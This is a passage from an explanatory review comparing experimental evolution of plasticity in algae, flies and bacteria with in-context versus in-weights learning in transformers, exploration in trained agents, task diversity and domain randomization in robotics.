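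On day 10, lines from less predictable environments were less plastic, as the theory predicts, and predictability accounted for 62% of the differences between lines. The relationship held on day 2 and from day 6 onwards. It was absent four hours after the transfer, when most of the change is passive swelling or shrinking, and on days 3 and 4, when the cells were dividing fastest and looked similar at both salinities. Microbiologists usually measure cultures during this fast growth, so they would have missed the effect.

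The treatments with $\rho = -0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$ bear most directly on whether the structure of variation matters more than its amount. They were equally predictable, but the typical jump was 73% larger at $\rho = -0.5$. Their lines evolved similar plasticity, though the groups were small, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are equal. When the correlation is negative, the formula for the best slope also gives a negative value, which means that cells in high salt should prepare for low salt. The distance measure has no direction, so it cannot show whether the lines evolved this reversal.

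Unpredictability weakened the response but did not eliminate it. Among individual cells, the salinity of the assay explained 20.5% of the variation in form, while the interaction between salinity and past predictability explained only 1.5%. The simple formula gives a best slope of zero when $\rho = 0$, but it assumes that the environment changes every generation. In the experiment, each salinity lasted three or four days, which is about three or four generations, so a cell that adjusted to it could still benefit for a while even if the next salinity was unpredictable.

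Four more populations spent the whole experiment at a constant 2.4 M and ended up about as plastic as those from highly predictable environments. If maintaining plasticity reduced fitness, they should have lost some of it, so the result suggests that responding wrongly did more harm than maintaining an unused ability.

### Genes, methylation and glycerol

Leung, Grulois and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability*, re-examined nine of these lines, three each at $\rho^2$ of 0, 0.25 and 0.81. They compared the form, gene activity and DNA methylation of cells after 24 hours at low and high salt. Methylation attaches small chemical tags to DNA, which can affect how active a gene is.

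As predicted, the number of gene transcripts whose level differed clearly between the two salinities rose with predictability, from 2,638 in the least predictable treatment to 2,844 in the intermediate one and 4,086 in the most predictable. Many of the same genes responded in all three treatments.

Methylation fit the prediction less well. The number of DNA regions whose methylation differed between salinities was 3, 78 and 29 in order of rising predictability, and no region differed in more than one treatment. The overall trend was in the predicted direction but just short of significance ($P = 0.057$). Changes in methylation were also mostly unrelated to changes in the activity of the nearest gene. Similar reaction norms can therefore have different molecular details, and the rule that is clear in the cell's form would have been hard to detect from methylation alone.

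In other lines from the same experiment, the plasticity of glycerol, which protects the cell against salt, was instead higher after unpredictable conditions. Lines from unpredictable conditions kept more glycerol than the others at medium and high salinity but not at low salinity, which made their response steeper. Leung and colleagues suggest that too little glycerol may do much more harm than too much, which would favour keeping a safety margin. The simple model leaves this out because it penalises errors in both directions equally. By analogy, an agent trained under uncertainty could become less responsive in one behaviour and more responsive in another, depending on which mistakes do more harm.

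### A marine alga that became more plastic

The *Dunaliella* lines experienced fluctuations that differed in predictability, and only four populations lived without fluctuation. In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga* (2014), Schaum and Collins mainly compared fluctuating with stable conditions. They evolved 16 lineages of the tiny alga *Ostreococcus* for 400 generations, with carbon dioxide either stable or reset each week to a random level. One stable and one fluctuating treatment stayed near today's level of about 430 parts per million, and the other two were centred on 1,000. They measured plasticity as the change in a lineage's oxygen production when its carbon dioxide rose.

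Near today's carbon dioxide level, plasticity rose in 11 of the 16 lineages under fluctuation, stayed the same in two and fell in three. In the matching stable treatment, it rose in four and stayed the same in 12. At high carbon dioxide, 56% of the populations became more plastic under fluctuation. Plasticity seemed to fall in 10 of the 16 lineages under stable high carbon dioxide, but some of these stopped growing when returned to today's level, so the researchers could not measure their plasticity. Lineages from the deep sea, where conditions are steadier, did not change significantly in any treatment.

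This seems to conflict with the *Dunaliella* results. Plasticity rose even though the weekly carbon dioxide levels were random, whereas *Dunaliella* became less plastic under random salinity than under constant salinity. One possible reason is that each carbon dioxide level lasted a whole week, so the current level remained a good cue for longer. The traits and species also differ, and Schaum and Collins did not vary predictability, so their experiment cannot resolve the conflict. It supports the claim that fluctuation can favour plasticity but does not show how much of the effect depends on the cue.

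Plasticity also predicted how much the algae later evolved, but not in which direction. Under fluctuating high carbon dioxide, lineages' initial plasticity explained up to 47% of the variation in how much their growth rates evolved. The algae first responded to extra carbon dioxide by dividing faster, but over hundreds of generations they evolved to divide more slowly again, and the slower-dividing cells survived heat better.

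### Flies at changing temperatures

The results in animals are less clear. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations. Three populations experienced a constant 27 °C, three a regular daily cycle between 21 and 33 °C, and three a random schedule. The random schedule used the same eight three-hour temperature steps as the daily cycle, but the researchers shuffled their order every week.

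Two assays tested the flies at five temperatures. In one, eggs went straight from the evolving populations to the test temperatures, so the results combined genetic change with any effects of the parents' surroundings. In the other, the flies first spent two generations at 27 °C, which removed most of those effects.

| Population history | Tested directly | Tested after two generations at 27 °C |
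|---|---|---|
| Regular cycle | Lifespan and egg number like the constant-temperature flies | Longer lives by generation 10, similar egg number |
| Random schedule | Death rate 21% higher, similar egg number | Similar lifespan, about 25% fewer eggs |

Either assay alone would have misled the researchers. The direct test did not show that flies from the regular cycle had evolved longer lives, or that flies from the random schedule laid fewer eggs. Similarly, a trained agent's behaviour in the middle of a long interaction reflects both what training stored in its weights and what it has picked up from its context.

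The theory's central prediction is about the slope of the reaction norm, and Vinton and colleagues found no difference in slope. Populations with different histories evolved different average survival and egg production, but their responses to temperature stayed parallel. This counts only mildly against the theory, because the experiment was short and the "random" schedule was mostly regular. Each shuffled sequence repeated every 24 hours for a week, so after the first day the temperatures followed a predictable cycle until the next Monday. All three random populations also had the same sequences, and the flies came from a stock that had lived at 25 °C since the 1970s.

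### Flies that learned where to lay their eggs

A fly's choice of where to lay eggs is closer to a goal than cell shape or lifespan is, because the fly acts on a preference and experimenters can control which preference increases its fitness. Kawecki's laboratory developed a selection procedure for this purpose, which he describes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*.

In each generation, flies were given two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For three hours, one surface contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid but cannot smell. The experimenters then replaced both surfaces with fresh, quinine-free ones and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the juice that had not been bitter. Because the bitter juice alternated between generations, an inherited preference for orange would help a fly choose correctly in only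 half of them, while remembering which juice had tasted bitter could help in all of them.

The learning score was the proportion of eggs that flies laid on orange after encountering bitter pineapple, minus the proportion that other flies laid on orange after encountering bitter orange. A score of 0 means no learning, and 1 means perfect learning. The original population showed no detectable learning on this test, and neither did unselected controls later. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations had evolved a clear learning response.

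In that design, the best choice kept changing while experience stayed fully reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, treated these as two separate variables. The fixity of the best action is how consistently the same choice is best from one generation to the next. The reliability of experience is how accurately a fly's experience indicates which choice will be best.

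We need to know both how often the same choice is right across generations and how reliable experience is, for the same reason as in the wet-and-dry example. If orange is the right choice in 70% of generations, learning is better when experience indicates the right choice 90% of the time, but an inherited preference for orange is better when experience does so only 60% of the time. The environment changes equally often in both cases. If orange is always right, learning has no advantage, however reliable experience is.

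The flies evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of environmental change and reliability of experience. In the doctoral thesis *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports that the two variables interacted to determine where learning evolved, so environmental change favoured learning only in some of these combinations.

A second experiment, which Dunlap and Stephens published in 2014, tested which experiences flies evolve to learn from. The two egg-laying sites now differed in both smell and colour. *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016), a blog post, explains that in some populations the pairing of quinine with colour was the best guide to which site to avoid, while in others it was the pairing with smell. The experiment combined different reliabilities of the two cues in a full factorial design to separate their effects.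 After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smell than about colour, and the reverse was true for populations with reliable colours. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news blog of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that the key variable was the "statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence."

Psychologists call such a bias prepared learning. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) compares the fly results with the finding that rats readily associate tastes with sickness, and sights and sounds with electric shock. Researchers can usually only guess at the history behind such a bias, but the fly experimenters had created that history themselves. A trained agent might likewise rely on whichever cue was reliable in training and be slow to use another that becomes informative later.

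Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, found that flies evolved better learning even when the same juice was always the right choice. This is probably because an inherited preference takes time to evolve, and until it does, a fly that can learn still does better. A constant environment may therefore favour flexibility at first, even if a fixed response would eventually serve just as well.

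The ability that the flies evolved was not limited to the task they were selected on. Flies selected with juice and quinine also became better at avoiding a smell that came with violent shaking, a task with a different punishment and a different behaviour. Kawecki reports that their larvae competed less well for food and that the adults lived shorter lives. This is better evidence that flexibility has drawbacks than anything in the *Dunaliella* experiment, though it concerns learning, which needs a nervous system, rather than plasticity in general.

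The laboratory lost Dunlap's evolved fly populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing, so nobody can retest them.

### Bacteria that switched at random

If no cue is available, theory predicts a compromise or a mixture. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, review their experiment in which a mixture evolved from scratch. They grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in three-day rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. After each round, they spread the cells on plates, discarded every colony that looked like the type that had started the round, and picked a single colony of a new type to start the next one.

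A line could survive each round only by producing a form that looked different, which ordinarily required a new mutation. In the ninth round, two of the 12 lines produced cells that switched at random between a form with a thick capsule and one mostly without, so any colony soon contained both. The line that the team analysed in detail had accumulated nine mutations, one for each change of appearance. The last changed a single DNA letter in *carB*, a gene for a metabolic enzyme, and was enough to cause switching even in the original strain. However, its success depended on the earlier mutations, which had left the switching cells' immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain.

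Fluctuation alone may not be enough for switching to evolve. In another group's experiment with *Salmonella*, described in the review, seven rounds of alternating selection produced no new switching types. Rainey and colleagues attribute their own result to excluding the common type, which rewarded novelty, and to restarting from a single cell, which removed the usual penalty for producing badly adapted offspring. They say the evidence suggests this but does not prove it. In a later mathematical model, though, switching could spread under these conditions even when it slowed growth.

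This is a special kind of bet-hedging. In the wet-and-dry example, a mixture succeeds because some members always suit the weather, whereas in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, being different mattered more than suiting either kind of broth. The closest parallel in training would be an opponent or a scoring rule that penalizes whatever the agent does most often. An agent that only lacks information about the right objective is in a different situation.

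### Which predictions the experiments support

The best-supported prediction is that organisms evolve more flexibility when cues are more reliable. It held for cell form in *Dunaliella*, across two strains and dozens of lines, and for learning in fruit flies, which are only distantly related to algae and respond by a different mechanism. The evidence that predictability matters more than the size of the environmental changes comes only from *Dunaliella*, and the evidence for random switching comes from two lines of one bacterium.

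The experiments gave the least support to the prediction that constant conditions produce fixed traits. *Dunaliella* kept its plasticity at constant salinity, most *Ostreococcus* lineages kept theirs when carbon dioxide was held near today's level, and flies evolved better learning even where one choice was always right. These results fit the version of the theory in which plasticity reduces fitness only slightly.

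The experiments were also short, so they could have missed small fitness disadvantages. A variant with a relative advantage $s$ multiplies its odds by about $1 + s$ each generation. If it starts at 10% of the population and has a 1% advantage, it reaches 94% after 500 generations but only 11% after 11. With a 0.1% advantage, it reaches only 15% after 500. The fly temperature experiment could therefore detect only strong selection on existing variants, and the *Dunaliella* experiment could easily have missed a slight fitness disadvantage of plasticity.

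None of these experiments tested how strongly rare conditions shape a trait. Only the work on flies whose best egg-laying choice changed between generations tested timescale, and at most partially.

We can learn even less about goals from these experiments. A cell's shape can show how strongly it responds to salt, but we can't use it to distinguish two objectives that would produce the same response. The same problem arises even with the egg-laying flies. They already avoided quinine, and selection improved their ability to associate its taste with a smell or a colour. In every generation of Kawecki's procedure, flies that avoided the juice that had been bitter also laid their eggs where the experimenters would keep them. To find out whether the flies had evolved to pursue avoiding that juice or laying eggs where they would survive, experimenters would need trials in which the eggs laid on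 the previously bitter juice were the ones that survived.

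## Do neural networks follow the same rule?

A laboratory can test algae or flies under only a few treatments, and each takes months. A small transformer takes about half an hour to train, so Ku and colleagues could train 819 of them and vary environmental stability and cue reliability separately. The trait they studied is whether a network answers a question using what training stored in its weights, which corresponds to a fixed trait, or using examples in its prompt, which corresponds to a plastic one.

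### Two tasks and a conflict test

In the first task, the network had to predict the height of a wave at a given point. The wave at training step $t$ was $f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t)$, and the prompt contained ten points on it. Ku and colleagues lowered cue reliability by adding random noise to the heights in the prompt. They set stability with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t.$$

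Here $\theta_t$ is the wave's amplitude and phase, and $\tilde\theta_t$ is a fresh random draw of both. The wave is redrawn at every step when $\alpha = 0$ and never changes when $\alpha = 1$.

The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two characters with labels, and the network then had to label one of them. The prompt's labels were correct with probability $\rho$, the measure of cue reliability. From one training step to the next, each hidden label stayed the same with probability $\gamma$, so the correlation between successive labels was $\alpha = 2\gamma - 1$. A network could do well by copying the label from the prompt or by remembering it from earlier training.

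These strategies usually give the same answer in training, so the researchers needed a test in which they conflict. They built prompts from a new task that had nothing to do with the current training task. The prompt then implied one answer and the training task another. If $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is the network's error measured against the prompt's answer, and $E_{\text{IWL}}$ its error against the training task's answer, the score is

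$$S = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}.$$

A network with an error of 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the training answer scores 0.9, which means it relies heavily on context. A network that ignores the prompt scores close to 0.

For each task, the researchers combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of cue reliability and trained three networks on every combination. Nine further settings, which varied the number of characters, brought the total to 819 networks. After 50,000 training steps, the networks broadly followed the biological rule. Those trained in stable environments answered mostly from their weights, and those trained in volatile environments with reliable cues answered mostly from context. In the Omniglot task, context use depended mostly on cue reliability until $\alpha$ reached about 0.95, then fell steeply as $\alpha$ approached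 1.

The drop may come so late because the weights can keep up only with labels that change slowly. At $\alpha = 0.95$, a label changes every 40 steps on average. Each step contains 128 prompts, so the model has to label a given character about once every 13 steps, or three times before its label changes. That gives the weights little chance to learn the label. At $\alpha = 0.999$, a label lasts 2,000 steps on average and the character comes up about 160 times. Similarly, in King and Hadfield's model, genes can follow an environment only if it changes slowly compared with the response to selection.

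The Omniglot results are also better evidence than the wave results that the structure of variation matters more than its amount. At every level of stability below 1, an Omniglot label is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in the long run, so only the persistence of labels differs. In the wave task, greater stability also reduces the amount of variation. The long-run variance of amplitude and phase is $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ times that of the fresh draws, or a ninth at $\alpha = 0.8$, so a single average wave fits much of a "stable" environment tolerably well.

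### Context use when the cue is perfect

When the prompt's labels were always correct, the Omniglot networks kept using context even if the hidden labels never changed. Ku and colleagues see this as a departure from biology, where plasticity should disappear in a constant environment because it reduces fitness. But the theory predicts this loss only if the reduction is substantial, and the *Dunaliella* lines at constant salinity also kept their plasticity. Ku and colleagues suggest that using context has almost no drawback for a trained network, or that 1,623 labels are too hard to memorize. Also, once copying always gives the right answer, little error remains to train the network to memorize.

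Perhaps the networks would have stopped using context if training had continued. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that networks that had learned to answer from context slowly switched to answering from their weights, even when the prompt always contained the label they needed. Earlier work in the same setting missed this decline because it stopped training at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Ku and colleagues trained their networks for 50,000 steps. Step counts from different tasks aren't directly comparable, but if networks still use context after a run of this length, that is weak evidence that they would keep using it.

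### The easier solution comes first

Researchers call this fading the transience of in-context learning. It looks like genetic assimilation, a parallel Ku and colleagues also draw. Their networks followed this pattern in the Omniglot task with constant labels, first relying on context and gradually shifting to relying on their weights. In the wave task at $\alpha = 0.8$, however, the order was reversed.

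Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. To measure the difficulty, they trained networks in environments that strongly favour one strategy and added up the error over the whole run, so a strategy that takes longer to learn has a larger total. For Omniglot, using the prompt was easier to learn, because the network only has to match the character being asked about to one of two in the prompt, whereas answering from weights means memorizing all 1,623 labels. For waves, answering from weights was easier to learn. A network can quickly learn one average curve, but to use the prompt it has to fit a new curve to ten points every time.

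They then varied the difficulty directly by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100 in steps, while keeping stability at 0.999 and cue reliability at 0.95. The networks relied mainly on context throughout when there were 1,623 characters, but with 100 they first answered from their weights, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to context.

This is a problem for a simple reading of transience as assimilation. A biologist who knew only the stability and the cue reliability would have predicted the same course for both vocabularies. In the small one, the change was the reverse of assimilation, since a response that had needed no cue came to depend on one, whereas Waddington's flies lost their dependence on heat after generations of selection for the trait. In these networks, the order depends on which solution they learn sooner.

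The later switch to context is odd, because with only 100 characters, it should be easy to keep the weights up to date with a label that lasts 2,000 steps, and the prompt is wrong 5% of the time. The training schedule may be partly responsible. Ku and colleagues shrank the weight updates along a cosine curve during training, so in the last few thousand steps the weights could barely adjust to a changed label, while the prompt stayed equally accurate. In King and Hadfield's formula, this would correspond to a loss of genetic variance, which makes a steeper reaction norm worthwhile.

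The end state can also differ from assimilation. In a simplified version of the original experiment, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network relied on its weights to match labels to images but still used the labels in the prompt, so unlike Waddington's final flies, it never became independent of the cue. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted gradually from in-context learning to the hybrid.

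Transience also occurs outside such artificial tasks. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether BERT-style language models could infer a word's part of speech from the surrounding sentence at different points in training. This ability fell to chance early in training for unfamiliar tokens, but faded much more slowly for familiar words in unusual roles. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a larger model on different collections of prompts could bring out either in-context or in-weights behaviour.

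### Learning takes time

The prompts in these tasks supply their information directly, but an agent that takes actions often has to spend time finding out what kind of environment it is in. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) showed in *Learning Not to Learn* that in such cases a fixed response can be best even when environments differ and experience is informative.

Their agent has $T$ turns. On each turn it chooses between a safe option, which always pays 0, and a risky one, which pays $\mu$ on average. The value of $\mu$ is constant within an episode, but each new episode brings a new value from a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payments vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. So $\sigma_p$ measures how much environments differ, and $\sigma_l$ how unreliable each experience is. If the agent tries the risky option $n$ times and then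 stays with whichever option looks better, its expected total is

$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\, P(\hat\mu > 0 \mid \mu)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the trial period. Each trial costs 1 on average, and the agent can use what it learns only in the turns that remain.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1, so the risky option is better in 16% of episodes. With 100 turns, the agent's best strategy is to try that option twice, for an average gain of about 2.3. With 20 turns, its best strategy is never to try it. If $\sigma_l$ rises to 5, never trying it is best even with 100 turns. The environments differ from one another by the same amount in all three cases.

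Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one turn to the next, across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. Some networks learned to explore, and others learned to take the safe option every time. The boundary between the two behaviours shifted with the length of the episode, much as the formula predicts. A hard-coded response therefore doesn't prove that training was uniform, because the episodes may have been too short for the agent to benefit from learning.

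Near the boundary, the two behaviours earn almost the same amount. At one such setting, the researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point. Some never tried the risky option, and the rest explored it to varying degrees. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Botero and colleagues' simulations also had sharp boundaries, but here the same environment produced two kinds of agent, so an average over all the networks would describe neither.

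Giannakakis and colleagues found that stationary networks evolved to learn little when rewards were noisy or the food's value changed too often. They also put the learning network in a simulated agent that moved around a plane in search of food. A second network controlled the agent's movement, and the two networks evolved together. As in the stationary networks, the evolved learning rate rose with the difference between the two sets of food values and fell as switches between them became more frequent. But the moving agents did not evolve the low learning rate that the stationary networks had when switches were very rare. This may be because the agents met too little food, and Giannakakis and colleagues say they would need more data to be sure.

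### How many tasks, and how different?

Developers usually broaden training by adding tasks to a fixed collection. The number of tasks partly determines whether the network memorizes the collection or learns a rule that also works on new tasks.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies this in three settings. In the simplest, each urn contains its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. A *memorizing* predictor works out which training urn the balls came from and uses the stored mixture for that urn. A *generalizing* predictor counts the colours drawn so far. If there are $m$ possible colours and $k$ of the first $t$ balls were red, it gives red a probability of $(k+1)/(t+m)$. With four colours and three reds in six draws, that is 4/10.

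The memorizing predictor uses the context to choose among stored answers, so only the generalizing predictor works on urns that were not in the training data. Both predictors respond to context, so this distinction is separate from the one between weights and context.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers in all three settings moved between these two kinds of behaviour. They modelled the log-odds that a network memorizes as

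$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta K,$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the training data, $\Delta K$ is a measure of how much more complex it is, and $\gamma$ and $a$ are fitted constants. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The other term grows with $N$, so the network eventually memorizes. The crossover comes at

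$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

More urns make the memorizing predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in fit, and both changes postpone the crossover. If $a$ were 0.5, halving that advantage, $\Delta L$, would make the network generalize for four times as long. As the model predicts, the delay before the crossover grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Larger networks memorized more readily.

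The number of tasks needed for generalization depends on how long training lasts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing for the urn problem from the statistics of the data, without fitted constants. The amount of data needed to learn the counting rule does not depend on the number of urns. To memorize $D$ urns with $m$ colours, a learner has to estimate about $Dm$ numbers, and after seeing $B$ balls its excess loss is roughly $Dm/2B$. For 512 urns and 32 colours, that is about 16,000 numbers, and the excess loss falls to about 0.05 after 160,000 balls. Trained transformers followed the same curve. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will always specialize to its training urns as data accumulates, unless something limits its size or its training.

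Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of such a limit. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends on the one before. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized the chains and never learned the full general rule. With more, they learned the general rule but later switched to memorizing. The time before the switch grew so steeply with the number of chains that it would become infinite at about 7,000, probably because the network cannot store that many. This upper threshold is extrapolated, because no finite run can show that generalization lasts forever.

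The lower threshold comes from a race between two circuits in the network, a general one and one that memorizes. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of the general circuit without changing the data, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling part of the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. At close to 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds split into two groups, much as the bandit networks had. Some learned the general rule quickly, and the others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar competition in a simpler transformer that learns pairs of symbols. Memory was enough for the usual pairs, so only the rare ones made context necessary.

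The number of tasks also doesn't show how much they differ. To separate the effects of number and difference, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 480 transformers in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a linear function $y = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a direction in ten-dimensional space that the network had to infer from examples. Training directions came from a cone around a fixed axis. The researchers varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the cone's half-angle from 15° to 180°, which includes every direction.

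| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cone | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, narrow cone | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, wide cone | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The change from the second row to the third came at a half-angle of about 120°, or about 135° when the examples were noisy. Training on thousands of similar tasks did not replace training on different ones, which supports the claim that the structure of variation matters more than its amount. On tasks inside their cone, the networks trained on narrow cones predicted better from a few examples than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, because training had already taught them roughly where the answer would lie.

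However, the networks generalized to the rest of the space only after training had covered most of it. In ten dimensions, a cone with a half-angle of 120° contains 94% of all directions. In three dimensions, where the change came at about the same angle, it contains 75%. Goddard and colleagues also point to other studies in which transformers failed when a different aspect of the problem changed, such as the distribution of the inputs.

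Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a related limit for a simplified transformer. If its training tasks come from several families, it can solve new tasks that combine those families in ways that never occurred in training, but it can't generalize beyond the space the families span. If the test tasks tilt out of that space by an angle $\theta$, the error rises by $q\sin^2\theta$, where $q$ is the number of dimensions the training tasks span. A standard transformer showed the same pattern. But spanning the space isn't always enough. When Goddard and colleagues drew training tasks from a narrow cone, their networks failed on tasks outside it, even though the cone spanned all ten dimensions.

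### From task solutions to goals

All these experiments measure how networks solve tasks. Training rewards the same thing throughout, such as an accurate prediction or a high payoff, while the answer or action that achieves it varies. A network that reads labels from its prompt has a flexible method, but we learn little from this about whether its objective would also vary with context.

Different strategies can look like different goals. Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents in a small maze with a low reward in a fixed place and medium and high rewards whose places changed between episodes. Agents trained on short episodes always walked to the low reward, those trained on longer episodes searched for the medium one, and those trained on the longest searched for the high one. Someone who watched only the trained agents might think they had three different goals, but they had all trained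 on the same rewards and differed only in how much time they had to search. They also did worse when episodes were longer or shorter than the ones they had trained on, because they kept using a strategy that suited the old length.

Looking inside an agent doesn't settle the matter either. In some of the foraging agents that Giannakakis and colleagues evolved, the learned food values were the reverse of the true ones. These agents foraged as well as the others because the network controlling their movement had evolved to read the values in reverse.

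Applying the results to goals assumes that a network learns which objective applies the same way it learns which label is correct. This is plausible if training rewards different objectives in different contexts and the context shows which one applies. The tidying robot then has the same kind of problem as a network in the urn experiment. A robot that has memorized its training homes would treat a new household like the most similar one it trained in, while a robot that has learned the general rule would work out the new residents' preferences from what it observes. A conflict test could distinguish the two, provided the robot can act on either set of preferences.

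We also have to assume that the training signal distinguishes the candidate goals. In the Omniglot task it usually does, since the network makes a measurable error whenever it follows a wrong label in the prompt or an outdated one in its weights. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, pursuing the wrong one produces no such error, and stability and cue reliability favor neither goal. The network may then acquire whichever goal is easier to learn, and if that is the wrong one, more training of the same kind will not correct it.

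## Does domain randomization produce fixed or adaptive behaviour?

Robotics engineers create fluctuating environments on purpose. A robot may need millions of attempts to learn a skill, so engineers often train it in a simulator, where attempts are quick and nothing breaks. But no simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy that depends on the simulated friction or lighting may fail on the real robot. Engineers therefore vary these properties at random during training, hoping the range will include the real values. This method is called domain randomization, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as the dominant remedy for the mismatch between simulation and reality.

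### Randomizing a simulator

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 properties, including the mass of each arm segment and the puck's friction. At the start of each episode they drew a new value for most of these properties, then held it fixed for the four seconds or so that the episode lasted. Friction, for example, ranged from 0.1 to 5. Sensor noise and the delay between actions varied at every step. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward across all these simulated worlds:

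$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of simulator settings, $\rho$ is the distribution they come from, $\tau$ is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, and $r$ is the reward. The settings affect the results of actions but do not appear in the reward. In biological terms, most conditions change between lifetimes and stay constant within one, so learning within a lifetime should be beneficial.

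Domain randomization is older than deep learning, as *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) points out. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed randomizing simulators to make evolved robot controllers more robust. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied it to deep networks that work from camera images. They trained a network to locate an object on a table, using only simulated pictures with random lights, camera positions and clutter, and with unrealistic textures such as random checks and colour gradients. On real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average.

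An object's colour doesn't affect where it is, so Tobin and colleagues' detector performed best by ignoring colour. This is the case $B = 0$ in the formula for the best slope, where the best response is flat however much the environment varies. Randomizing an irrelevant property like colour teaches a network to ignore it. Friction is different, because the right push depends on it. When friction is randomized, a network performs better if it can estimate the friction and adjust its push, which requires some source of information about the friction.

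### The same training with and without memory

Suppose a gripper has to lift objects whose friction it cannot observe. Half of them are rough and need a grip force of 1 newton, and half are slippery and need 5. Each attempt earns 10 points if it lifts the object and loses 1 point per newton of force, since squeezing can do damage. Each episode consists of $T$ attempts with one object.

A gripper without memory has to squeeze equally hard every time. A 5-newton squeeze always works and earns 5 points, while a 1-newton squeeze works half the time and earns 4 on average. Training therefore produces a gripper that squeezes everything hard, including rough objects.

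A gripper with memory can start with 1 newton and switch to 5 if the object slips. Its first attempt earns 4 points on average and reveals the friction. Each later attempt earns 9 points with a rough object and 5 with a slippery one, an average of 7. The average total over $T$ attempts is $4 + 7(T-1) = 7T - 3$.

| Attempts per episode | Hard squeeze every time | Test, then adjust | Friction known in advance |
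|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 50 | 67 | 70 |

Both grippers train on the same objects in the same proportions, but the one without memory learns a fixed response, while the one with memory learns a flexible one. Memory doesn't help if there is only one attempt, just as Lange and Sprekeler's agents didn't explore when episodes were short. The best fixed response depends on the proportions. If only one object in ten is slippery, the gripper without memory does better with a gentle squeeze, which earns 8 points on average but drops every slippery object.

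Because it doesn't know the friction, the gripper with memory loses 3 points per episode, however long the episode lasts, whereas the gripper without memory loses 2 points per attempt. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume that there is a finite set of simulated worlds that share a reward function but respond differently to actions, that the real world is one of them, and that the agent can recover from any situation. Over $H$ steps, the best policy under randomization falls short of one designed for the real world by an amount that grows no faster than about $\sqrt{H}$, or $\log^3 H$ if the worlds are easy to tell apart, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the policy has no memory, the shortfall can keep growing in proportion to $H$.

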